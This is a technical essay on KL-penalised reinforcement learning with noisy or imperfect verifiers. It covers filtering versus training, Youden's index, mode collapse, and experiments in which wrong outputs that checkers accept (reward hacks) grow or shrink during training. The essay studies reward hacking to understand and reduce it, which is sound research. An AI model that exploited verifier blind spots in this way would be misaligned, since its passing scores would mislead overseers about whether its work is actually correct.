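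Repeated filtering has the same weakness, and the hack overtakes the honest answer at the sixteenth round. But filtering keeps more answers honest at the same average pass probability. Three rounds bring that probability to 81% with 90% honest answers, while training tuned to the same probability gives about 83% honest answers. This happens because the logarithm is steep at low pass probabilities and flatter near 1. When filtering and training reduce poor answers by the same factor relative to honest ones, filtering boosts the hack less. This holds whenever the hack is the most likely to pass and the poor answer the least likely.

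A single pass of filtering can multiply an output's share by at most 1 divided by the overall pass rate, which is about 3 here. KL-penalised training at β = 0.05 multiplies the hack's share by nearly 29.

### Averaging before or after the exponential

There are two natural ways to extend the tilted distribution to a general random reward. KL-penalised training leads to the one that averages the reward before taking the exponential, giving the factor exp(E[r]/β). The other takes the exponential of each score before averaging, giving E[exp(r/β)].

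A developer can imitate training by drawing many outputs from the reference model, scoring each once, and resampling them with weights exp(r/β). When the number of draws is large, this gives the tilted distribution if the reward is deterministic. A noisy reward gives a distribution proportional to π0(y) · E[exp(r/β)] instead, because outputs that happened to get high scores receive extra weight. The developer may not notice the difference.

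With a pass/fail reward, the second factor is 1 − p + p · exp(1/β). When β is small, the last term dominates, so the factor is nearly proportional to p. Filtering once with a random reward therefore gives the small-β limit of the second weighting. When the reward is deterministic, the two weightings are identical, so training and filtering have the same limit.

The second factor is never smaller than the first, and the gap grows with the spread of the scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that if an output's scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the second weighting gives it an effective reward of μ + σ²/(2β). Suppose one output always scores 0.5, while another's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. At β = 0.1, the first weighting favours the steady output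 by a factor of e, about 2.7. The second favours the variable output by the same factor, because its effective reward is 0.4 + 0.04/0.2 = 0.6.

This preference for variance was a known problem in robotics and control before it came up in language models. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes an agent that takes a series of actions in a partly random environment. For each step, Levine adds a yes/no variable for whether the step was optimal, and sets the probability of "yes" to exp(r), after shifting the rewards so that none is above zero. Levine then assumes that every step was optimal and infers the agent's actions from that.

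In a deterministic environment, this inference gives a sensible policy that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness in its actions. In a random environment, it values an action by the logarithm of the average exponentiated value of what follows. One excellent outcome can dominate that average even if terrible outcomes are likely, so the agent takes reckless risks. Levine attributes this to the inference changing the probabilities of the environment's chance events as well as those of the actions, which makes the agent plan as if it had some control over chance events.

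Learning that a neighbour became a millionaire overnight should make us think it more likely that she had bought a lottery ticket, even though buying a ticket is a bad way to get rich.

Levine's remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and vary only the policy, looking for the closest match to the inferred distribution. This is a form of variational inference, and it restores the ordinary expected value of what follows an action. For a language model, the verifier's coin tosses take the place of the environment. Let q be their true distribution, and let ρ(y, ε) be any joint distribution of outputs and tosses. Consider the objective

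E_ρ[ r(y, ε) ] − β · KL( ρ ‖ π0 · q )

If ρ is unrestricted, the optimum is proportional to π0(y) · q(ε) · exp(r(y, ε)/β), and summing over the tosses gives the second weighting. If ρ must be a policy times the true q, the divergence reduces to KL(π‖π0), and the optimum is the first weighting. Training imposes this restriction because an update changes the model's weights but not the distribution of the verifier's tosses.

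Filtering does select on luck, since the developer throws away outputs that had unlucky tosses. But passing by chance doesn't make a poor answer any better for the person who later reads it.

The distinction matters for current work on agents. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) imitate KL-penalised training for models that outsiders can use but not retrain. They run several copies of an agent in parallel, periodically dropping unpromising runs and duplicating promising ones. On a shopping site, simulated science experiments and a crafting game, the method beat prompting, and with enough computation it also beat GRPO baselines.

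Hwang and colleagues treat the environment's responses as part of the policy, so their target uses the second weighting, which weights each situation by the average of exp(future reward/β). They describe this target as the optimum of KL-penalised training. That is correct under their convention or in a deterministic environment, but an agent trained in a random environment could not change how the environment responds, so its optimum would differ. Their implementation is somewhat closer to the first weighting, because they train their value model to predict plain future reward rather than the logarithm of that exponential average.

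### Risk-averse rewards

Some developers want the opposite of a preference for variance. If several reward models disagree about an output, a high average may mean only that some of them are wrong, so a cautious developer lowers the output's reward. Hahami and colleagues derive a rule for this by imagining an adversary who can change the distribution of an output's reward but pays a KL penalty for doing so. The resulting reward is

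r_cautious(y) = −β · log E[ exp( −r / β ) ]

For normally distributed scores, this equals μ − σ²/(2β), whereas the optimistic value adds σ²/(2β) to μ. In the example with a steady and a variable output, the variable output's effective reward falls to 0.2, and the optimum favours the steady one by a factor of e³, about 20.

The formula includes, as special cases, three rules that developers already used to combine the scores of several reward models. It becomes the plain average when β is very large and the lowest score when β is very small. In between, for normally distributed scores, it is the average minus a multiple of the variance. Developers had previously tuned this multiple by hand, and Hahami and colleagues suggest 1/(2β) as the default. They note that with five reward models, the estimate of the variance has a relative error of about 71%. They also note that at small β, the formula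 for normally distributed scores can give a reward lower than any of the models' scores, which no distribution over those scores could justify.

This kind of caution is useful when a developer is uncertain about fixed error, because disagreement between reward models is a sign that some of them are mistaken. It is less useful for fresh noise, which the developer can average away.

Applying the cautious rule to fresh pass/fail noise can make hacking worse. As β approaches zero, the rule multiplies each output's probability by 1/(1 − p). In the worked example, this factor is 5 for the honest answer, 20 for the hack and 1.1 for the poor answer, and the final shares are 56%, 15% and 28% respectively. The hack gets the largest factor because its verdicts are the most consistent. The rule would reduce the hack's share only if some scorers detected it, and Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that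 reward models in a group can share failures.

### When errors depend only on correctness

In the worked example, the harm came from the hack's higher pass probability. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts every correct output with probability 0.9 and every wrong one with probability 0.2. Let c(y) be 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones. The mean reward is then

p(y) = 0.2 + 0.7 · c(y)

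Only differences in reward affect the tilted distribution, so the constant 0.2 has no effect. The factor of 0.7 shrinks the difference in reward between correct and wrong outputs, which is equivalent to training on perfect verdicts with a penalty weight of β/0.7. Noisy training at β = 0.1 therefore has the same optimum as clean training at β ≈ 0.143.

If the reference model is correct 10% of the time, then 0.09/(0.09 + 0.18), or 33%, of the outputs that survive one pass through this filter are correct. Training at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a correct output by e⁷, about 1,100, which raises the share of correct outputs to 99%. The optimal policy keeps the reference model's proportions among correct outputs because they all have the same pass probability. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference model with all wrong outputs removed, even though each individual verdict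 is unreliable.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) give the general formula in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. If ρ⁺ is the chance of accepting a wrong output and ρ⁻ the chance of rejecting a correct one, the mean reward is ρ⁺ + J · c(y), where J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. J, known as Youden's index, is the probability that a correct output passes minus the probability that a wrong one does. Training multiplies the odds of a correct output by exp(J/β), so it helps when J is positive, has no effect on the optimum when J is zero, and makes the model worse when J is negative.

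Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning but can also lower final accuracy under a KL penalty. The formula explains the lower accuracy. At β = 0.3, the same reference model would reach 76% correct with perfect verdicts but only 53% with the 0.9/0.2 verifier. Reducing β to 0.21 would bring accuracy back to 76%.

Another option is to correct the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model the verifier as a channel with separate false-positive and false-negative rates. Subtracting ρ⁺ from each verdict and dividing by J gives a reward whose average equals true correctness. For the 0.9/0.2 verifier, a pass then earns about 1.14 and a failure about −0.29. In the KL-penalised objective, this correction has the same optimum as keeping the original verdicts and multiplying β by 0.7.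 Cai and colleagues tested two corrections and report that both improved reasoning under synthetic and real verifier noise.

Fresh noise is therefore harmless to the optimum if it leaves every output's mean score unchanged, or if its error rates depend only on correctness and J is positive. In the second case, the developer may need a smaller β. Noise becomes exploitable when some wrong outputs have higher mean scores than correct ones. If pass probability varies only among correct outputs, a small β reduces variety without reducing correctness.

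A model can learn to exploit fresh noise even though nobody can predict an individual verdict. In the worked example, the hack fails at random one time in twenty, and training still favours it. Gupta and Joshi call errors random only if they are independent of the question and the response once correctness is known. Errors that depend on something like format or a keyword are systematic. By their definition, the hack benefits from a systematic error.

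Harmless noise can also make exploitable errors worse by leading the developer to choose a smaller β. Suppose J is 0.3 and the developer lowers β from 0.1 to 0.03 to compensate. If a few wrong outputs pass 5 percentage points more often than correct ones, training now multiplies their odds relative to correct outputs by 5.3 instead of 1.6.

### Experiments with random flips

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested whether the sign of J determines the direction of learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems and tested it on 594 others. The model wrote eight programs per problem. Unit tests judged each program, and the researchers then flipped the verdicts independently at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, with no KL penalty. The model solved about 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt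 before training, and afterwards it solved these shares:

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Solved on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. The collapse at J = −0.1 is striking because that verifier is only slightly worse than chance. Rad and colleagues mention that the software gives zero reward to programs cut off at the length limit, which may have lowered the effective J further.

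Rad and colleagues make the stronger claim that a positive J affects how fast the model learns but not its final performance, so that J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect verifier. Their experiment does not establish this, because all the noisy runs finished below the clean one, and they say they are agnostic about what longer training would do. In their analysis, training with a KL penalty leads to a stable mixture of correct and wrong outputs, with a smaller share of wrong outputs than the reference model when J is positive and a larger share when J is negative. This agrees in direction with the exp(J/β) formula, but their runs had no KL penalty, so they could not test it.

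The two rows with J = 0.3 would have the same KL-penalised optimum, yet the lax verifier, which accepts wrong programs, did more damage than the strict one, which rejects correct programs. This is probably because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores. When most programs are wrong, accepting 70% of them makes the scores vary a lot, which shrinks the update. At the model's starting accuracy, the push towards correct programs is about 2.3 times as strong with the strict verifier as with the lax one, according to Rad and colleagues' formula.

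Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied how errors group together. They used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each, training on 374 problems and validating on 90. The main model was Qwen3 8B, with 16 programs per problem and again no KL penalty. In the main series, each time a problem came up, they randomly decided whether to invert every test result for all 16 programs.

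The clean runs scored 0.890, averaged over two late checkpoints. The score is the average share of tests passed, minus a deduction for badly formatted answers. The noisy runs stayed within 1 percentage point of this at flip rates up to 20%, and lost 1.4 points at 25% and 2.0 points at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Heavier noise clearly hurt performance, lowering the best scores by about 8 points at 40% and 30 points at 50%.

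Even at 50%, where the test results contain no information on average, the best score rose from 0.49 before training to 0.60. Plesner and colleagues had not corrupted the 0.25 deduction for programs not presented as a code block. The model could still learn the format from that deduction, so some of the apparent tolerance to noise in the other runs may also come from learning the format.

They also compared four ways of flipping 10% of the test results. All four give the same mean reward, p + (1 − 2p) · r, where p is the flip rate and r the clean score. With Qwen3 8B, the clean runs reached a best score of 0.900. The best score was 0.891 when each flip affected the whole group, 0.893 when it affected one test for every program in the group, 0.864 when it affected all of one program's tests, and 0.854 when it affected a single result. Inverting a whole group's scores exactly reverses the update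 for that group, so at a 10% flip rate the average update keeps its direction. Flipping results separately for each program can reorder programs within a group, and GRPO then divides by a standard deviation that also contains the noise. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, but they suggest that the mean reward alone doesn't predict how well a finite GRPO run will do.

In other experiments, random reward errors hurt some models much more than others. Gupta and Joshi report that, in experiments by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when 40% of questions had flipped rewards, down from 76% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues did use a KL penalty, and random flips lowered their models' scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. They had also removed the usual clipping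 of updates, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the penalty may explain only part of the loss.

In the controlled experiments by Rad and colleagues and by Plesner and colleagues, the flip rates stay constant during training and do not depend on how a program is written. No wrong program can earn a higher mean score than a correct one by using a particular style, so the hack in the worked example cannot occur under these noise models. Plesner and colleagues say that their flips do not represent persistent blind spots in a verifier.

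Plesner and colleagues also ran training with language models as judges, which comes closer to real errors. The judges predicted whether each test would pass, with sampling randomness turned off, so most of their error was probably fixed rather than random. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.704 early in training and fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, and they did not identify what the policy had learned to exploit.

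## Why a trained model can concentrate on a few outputs

With a deterministic pass/fail reward and a small β, the ideal policy filters out the reference model's failing outputs and keeps the passing ones in their original proportions. Real trained models often don't preserve these proportions. They pass more often on a single attempt, but their outputs become more alike. This may happen because the network can't represent the filtered distribution, because training doesn't reach it even if the network can represent it, or because the code computes the gradient of the KL penalty incorrectly.

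### Training without a penalty

At β = 0, all policies that always pass score equally on the objective, but the updates favour outputs that are already common. Suppose the policy is a table with one number per output, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of those numbers. Exact gradient ascent on the average reward r̄ changes each number in proportion to π(y) · (r(y) − r̄). If two passing outputs have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 and everything else fails, r̄ is 0.6. With a step size of 1, their numbers rise by 0.16 and 0.08. The odds between them go from 2 to about 2.17 in one step, although both have the same reward. Sampling adds to the problem because a rare passing output gains nothing directly from a batch it doesn't appear in.

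*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the expected-reward objective, and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. In the table example, the rarer output's probability then grows faster until the two outputs are equally likely. This preserves variety but differs from filtering, which would have kept the odds at 2.

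### Forward and reverse KL

Maximising the KL-penalised objective is the same as minimising KL(π‖π*), where the target π* is the tilted distribution. This is the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's outputs, whereas the forward KL, KL(π*‖π), averages over the target's. Both are zero only when the policy equals the target, so the choice between them matters when the policy can't match the target or training stops early.

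Suppose a target consists of three separate clusters of outputs with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a policy can reproduce only one cluster. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves that the reverse KL is then −ln(weight), where the weight is that of the reproduced cluster. This gives 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61 nats, so the policy minimises the reverse KL by reproducing the largest cluster. The forward KL is infinite for all three choices, because each one gives zero probability to outputs that the target produces.

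The forward KL has a drawback too, because minimising it can put a lot of probability where the target has very little. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) fits a single bell curve to a target with two equal peaks. Minimising the reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimising the forward KL centres it between them. A language model trained to cover the whole target can therefore produce more wrong outputs.

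### Pass rate against closeness to the reference model

Dymetman uses an identity to show how this preference plays out when β is small. For two policies π and π′ with pass rates s and s′,

KL(π‖π*) − KL(π′‖π*) = [ KL(π‖π0) − KL(π′‖π0) ] + (s′ − s)/β

If the left side is positive, π′ is closer to the target than π and scores higher. The bracket compares how far the two policies have moved from the reference model π0, and it doesn't depend on β. If π′ passes even slightly more often than π, the last term grows without limit as β shrinks, so π′ eventually scores higher, however far it has moved from π0.

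In Dymetman's example with five outputs, one policy passes 93% of the time and is close to the filtered distribution, at a total variation distance of 0.07. Another passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one output, and its distance from the filtered distribution is 0.54. Their divergences from π0 are about 0.44 and 1.22 nats. The concentrated policy's pass rate is 0.05 higher and its divergence is 0.78 nats larger, so it scores higher on the KL-penalised objective when β is below about 0.064.

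The tilted distribution would beat both, but a language model may not be able to represent it. A model can produce one memorised output just by giving high probability to the right next token at each position. To match the filtered distribution, it has to predict, at every step, the chance that an output continuing from each possible next token will pass, multiply that token's reference probability by this chance, and then rescale. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple verifiers, no standard token-by-token model can do this.

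### An example with 27 sequences

Dymetman tested the argument on a model small enough to compute exactly. An output has three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible outputs. An output passes if its first and last tokens match, which is true of 9 of them. The reference model chooses the last token based on both earlier tokens and passes about 35% of the time. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it can't use the first token to pick a match.

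He ran gradient ascent on the KL-penalised objective from π0 for a range of β. The entropy of the outputs, which measures how spread out they are, starts at about 3.1 nats, equivalent to 22 equally likely sequences. The filtered distribution has an entropy of about 2.0 nats, equivalent to 7 equally likely sequences.

| β | Entropy (nats) | Most common sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest widely spread |
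| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

At β = 0.2, the policy has learned to repeat the same token throughout, which works without access to the first token. At β = 0.1 and below, nearly all outputs are 000. The other six passing sequences, which make up about 49% of the filtered distribution, almost never appear.

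The total variation distance from the filtered distribution falls at first, as failures disappear, and then rises to about 0.67. Dymetman found a policy in the same family with a distance of about 0.37, and his search may have missed a closer one. He got the same pattern with eight randomly generated reference models.

These closer policies fail much more often. The one that minimises the forward KL passes only 39% of the time, barely more than the reference model. A policy in this family that always passes can produce at most three sequences, one for each middle token, because the middle token must determine the last token and therefore the first. A developer who needs reliable outputs has to give up variety here, whichever divergence they choose.

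The limited family doesn't explain the whole collapse. A policy that produced only 000, 111 and 222, in the reference model's proportions, would also always pass. From Dymetman's figures, its divergence from π0 would be about 1.7 nats, compared with about 2.2 for always producing 000, so it would score higher at every positive β. Its distance from the filtered distribution would be about 0.49. The last stage of the collapse, from three sequences to one, must therefore come from the gradient ascent. At β = 0.01 the two policies' scores differ by only about 0.004, so the penalty does very little to pull the policy back once it has concentrated on 000.

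### How the path of training matters

Dymetman also tried a policy that could see both earlier tokens, so the family contained the filtered distribution. Gradient ascent from π0 still collapsed when β was small. Starting from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, which suggests lowering β in stages might help.

Other toy experiments have preserved diversity better. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, used 100 possible actions, with two separate groups of 25 earning a reward. GRPO kept both groups for any positive β, but self-distillation collapsed. In self-distillation, the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen one of its correct answers. The copy favours outputs that resemble that answer, and common answers are the most likely to be shown. Even the optimal policy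 under this method can be less varied than the reference model.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs with several valid routes. The model trained with GRPO used relatively few kinds of route, and the one trained with self-distillation used even fewer. Adding a reward for taking a different route from the other samples in the group made the GRPO model's routes significantly more varied.

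Researchers disagree about whether the objective itself causes this concentration. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) cites a 2026 conference paper by GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues titled *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*. Mode collapse means losing all but a few of a distribution's peaks, or modes. The title describes the ideal optimum better for finely graded rewards than for pass/fail rewards, which preserve the proportions among passing outputs. But with pass/fail rewards, if one correct solution is 99 times as common as another under π0, it stays 99 times as common at the optimum, so the objective won't correct a lack of variety already present in π0.

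*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the formula for the optimum. It argues that a KL penalty prevents collapse because the optimal policy gives every output some probability if the reference model does. The optimal policy does have this property, but a policy that produces one answer 99.8% of the time can have it too. The proof also assumes that the policy can be any distribution.

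### Errors in the gradient of the penalty

A policy can also lose variety when the gradient of the KL penalty is computed incorrectly, an error Tang and Munos found in open-source code. The policy affects the KL divergence through both the log-ratio and which outputs it samples, but differentiating an estimate of the divergence accounts only for the log-ratio. The gradient of the simplest estimate averages to zero, and when Tang and Munos used it in small experiments to bring two distributions together, the distributions drifted further apart. Half the squared log-ratio is a biased estimate of the divergence, but differentiating it happens to give the correct gradient.

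For the lower-variance estimate, which in effect penalises KL(π0‖π), they give the optimum as

π(y) = β · π0(y) / (c − r(y))

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. With a pass/fail reward, all passing outputs have the same denominator, so they still keep their proportions. What changes is the pass rate. For a reference model that passes 10% of the time, a β of 0.228 should give 90%, but with the swapped penalty it gives about 80%. This mistake therefore doesn't reduce variety at the optimum, whereas the zero-average gradient removes the protection altogether.

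Many projects also compute a penalty for each token and sum the penalties. Tang and Munos show that this omits how an early token affects the divergence at later ones, so it gives at best part of the full gradient.

### Accuracy with one attempt and with many

Researchers usually measure this kind of loss with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples passes. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 25.5% and its average pass@256 is about 96%. If training changes the two solve rates to 100% and 0%, average pass@1 nearly doubles to 50%, but average pass@256 falls to 50%.

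The tilted distribution raises the pass rate on every problem that the reference model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so it raises pass@k for every k and cannot cause such a fall. If pass@256 falls on the problems used in training, the policy has not reached the ideal optimum.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew to the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter original model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In a separate run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved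 at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) gradually fell.

Lucky guesses could explain some of this, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models still solved. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The researchers also raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random, until its entropy matched the original's. This narrowed the gap only slightly, so the trained model's lower entropy explains only part of it.

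Yue and colleagues conclude that current methods make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and don't teach it new ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes this in its title. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) cites another reply, whose title claims that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually contain a correct solution. If training made a model routinely produce a solution it used to find once in a million samples, that would be a new ability for most practical purposes. Yue and colleagues' evidence for narrower coverage is stronger than their evidence that reinforcement learning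 can't produce anything new.

In their experiments, adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but gave a much lower pass@128 than training without it. This is puzzling because such a small penalty should hardly matter. An output that has become ten times as likely is penalised by only 0.0023, while the reward for passing is 1. Variation between runs or a faulty gradient might explain the drop.

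### Training towards the filtered distribution

If the reverse KL encourages collapse, developers could train the policy towards the filtered distribution f using a different divergence. The simplest way is to train on the reference model's passing samples with the ordinary text-prediction loss. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) shows that this minimises the forward KL from f to the policy. However, the reference model may rarely produce passing samples, and the policy can overfit to a fixed pool of them.

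Their own method samples from the current policy and gives each output the reward

( f(y) / π(y) )^(1−α) − 1

with a cap of 10. The setting α moves between the forward KL at 0 and the reverse KL as it approaches 1. At α = 0.25, a correct output that f produces 16 times as often as the policy does earns 7, and one that both produce equally often earns 0. Failures earn −1. The policy therefore gains most from correct outputs it has been neglecting. When α is close to 1, nearly all correct outputs earn about 0, so the method behaves like plain pass/fail training. Computing f requires the reference model's pass rate on each problem. Kruszewski and colleagues estimated it from four samples per problem, and found no clear benefit from using 128.

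They tested the method in Lean, a programming language whose software checks mathematical proofs. The reference model was a 7-billion-parameter prover from DeepSeek. They trained it on about 10,000 problems for 200 steps, then sampled 256 proof attempts for each of 200 other problems, so solving one more problem raises pass@256 by half a percentage point.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
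| Reference model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO without a penalty solved 11 fewer problems than the reference model when each had 256 attempts. Its proofs also used a narrower range of earlier theorems, and the entropy of those choices fell from 4.14 to 2.60 nats. On one problem, all 16 of its sampled proofs were identical. Setting α to 0.25 gave the best coverage, but it solved only four more problems than the reference model and three more than GRPO with β = 0.1. The steady trade-off as α changes is more convincing than any one comparison. A developer can choose a point on that trade-off, but no setting was best on both measures.

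None of these policies comes close to the filtered distribution, which would pass every time on any problem the reference model can solve. The results cover only one model and one kind of task. Kruszewski and colleagues also report that training is unstable at low α without the cap.

Other attempts to use the forward KL have had mixed results. Computing it exactly requires summing over every possible output, and a route-planning problem with 20 cities has about 10¹⁸ possible tours. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), which gives this example, instead matches the target's proportions within each group of samples. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that a reverse KL penalty towards the reference model beat a forward one in mathematics, probably because the forward penalty kept outputs more random than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with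 Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that the forward direction worked significantly better, but its penalty was towards a modified copy of the current policy. Neither comparison used the filtered distribution as the target.

It is also unclear why a lower α helps. It may lead to a better policy among those the network can represent, or it may just keep the model from concentrating on a few outputs too early in training. Kruszewski and colleagues propose testing this by starting with a low α and raising it during training. If the final model keeps more variety than one trained at the high value throughout, the path of training matters; otherwise, the network's limits are the more likely cause.

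## Wrong outputs that the checker accepts

A test suite that misses a bug accepts the buggy program on every run, so that program's pass probability is 1, the same as a correct program's. The reward therefore favours neither program, and the ideal policy under KL-penalised training produces the two in the same ratio as the reference model. Some experiments come close to this prediction, but in others the wrong outputs almost disappear or come to dominate.

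### What the ideal policy inherits

The hack share is the fraction of accepted outputs that are wrong. In the earlier example, filtering raised false positives from 2% to 20% of all outputs, but the hack share was 20% both before and after.

If the verifier is deterministic and accepts every correct output, tilting never makes a correct output less likely. A fall in true accuracy on any prompt is therefore a sign that training has departed from the ideal policy. A rise in hacks is not such a sign, because tilting can also raise the probability of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts.

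The hack share pooled over several prompts can rise even when no single prompt's share changes:

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs accepted before training | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Hack share before training | 5% | 50% | 9.5% |
| Hack share after ideal filtering | 5% | 50% | 27.5% |

Before training, nine in ten accepted outputs come from the easy prompt. After filtering, half come from each prompt, so the hard prompt's errors count for more. The pooled share rises whenever prompts with low pass rates have higher hack shares. This is probably common, because a model that can't solve a problem will pass mainly when the checker makes a mistake. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) calculates that ideal filtering alone would raise the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points in its experiment, so it averages the shares of individual prompts instead.

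### How a reward on one prompt affects others

The ideal policy can adjust each prompt's outputs separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt. An update that makes an answer more likely on one prompt therefore usually changes its probability on others.

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer on many prompts, and the verifier accepts it on some of them. Let V be the policy's pass rate, which for simplicity is the same on every prompt. After GRPO or a similar method subtracts the average score, the wrong answer gets 1 − V on prompts that accept it and −V on prompts that reject it. If u is the fraction of its occurrences that fall on accepting prompts, the average push is

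u · (1 − V) − (1 − u) · V = u − V

With a pass rate of 0.6, a wrong answer with u = 0.25 gets a push of −0.35, and one with u = 0.9 gets +0.30. If these pushes generalise across prompts, training makes the first answer less likely on every prompt and the second more likely. The pass rate is the threshold between the two outcomes, and it rises as the model improves, so a hack can grow early in training and shrink later. If the checker accepts the wrong answer on every prompt, u is 1 and this mechanism never pushes the answer down.

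Li and colleagues start from a known formula for exact gradient ascent with very small steps and no KL penalty:

d/dt log π(y|x) = (1/N) · Σ_{x′} Cov_{y′∼π(·|x′)} [ r(x′, y′), K((x, y), (x′, y′)) ]

Here x and x′ are prompts, N is the number of prompts, and K is the inner product of the gradients of log π(y|x) and log π(y′|x′). K measures how much a step that makes y′ more likely on x′ also makes y more likely on x. If each prompt had its own parameters, K would be zero for any two different prompts, and rewards on other prompts would not affect π(y|x).

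The u − V rule describes the part of this sum where the same wrong answer occurs on different prompts. In the exact version, K sets how much each occurrence counts towards u. The verifier's overall false-positive rate doesn't appear in the rule, so two verifiers that accept the same number of wrong answers can push the model in opposite directions.

### An experiment with 64 multiplication problems

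Li and colleagues tested this on a problem small enough that they could calculate the policy's full output distribution after every step, without sampling error. The prompts are the 64 products of two digits from 2 to 9, and an output is one of the 100 two-digit strings. The policy is a transformer with about 100,000 parameters.

For each problem, the verifier accepts the correct product and one designated wrong string. The false-positive rate is therefore the same in every condition. Only the number of problems that share a wrong string varies, from one, where each problem has its own, to all 64.

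The researchers first trained the network so that it solved some problems up to about 90% of the time and others almost never. Demonstrations of the accepted wrong strings made up 3% of this training target. The resulting reference model had a true accuracy of 0.441 and an average hack share of 0.128. They then ran reinforcement learning without a KL penalty for 400 steps, ten times per condition. They tried five learning rates, which set the size of each update, and chose the smallest whose final verifier reward was within 0.001 of the best, as a developer without access to the true answers might.

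When each problem had its own wrong string, the hack share fell to 0.025 and true accuracy rose to 0.974. When all problems shared one wrong string, the hack share ended at 0.160 and accuracy at 0.840. The fall occurred in all ten runs, so it is solid evidence of suppression. The rise to 0.160 is much weaker evidence of amplification, because the standard error is 0.050, one run reached 0.56, and the median run finished at 0.11, below the starting point.

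Larger updates made the amplification unmistakable. The changes in hack share at each learning rate were:

| Learning rate | Each problem has its own wrong string | All problems share one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| 0.03 | +0.331 | +0.651 (training diverged) |

At every learning rate, the shared wrong string ended with a higher hack share than the unshared strings. Whether training suppressed or amplified a given string depended on the learning rate. At 0.01, even the unshared strings became more common, and accuracy in that condition fell to 0.275.

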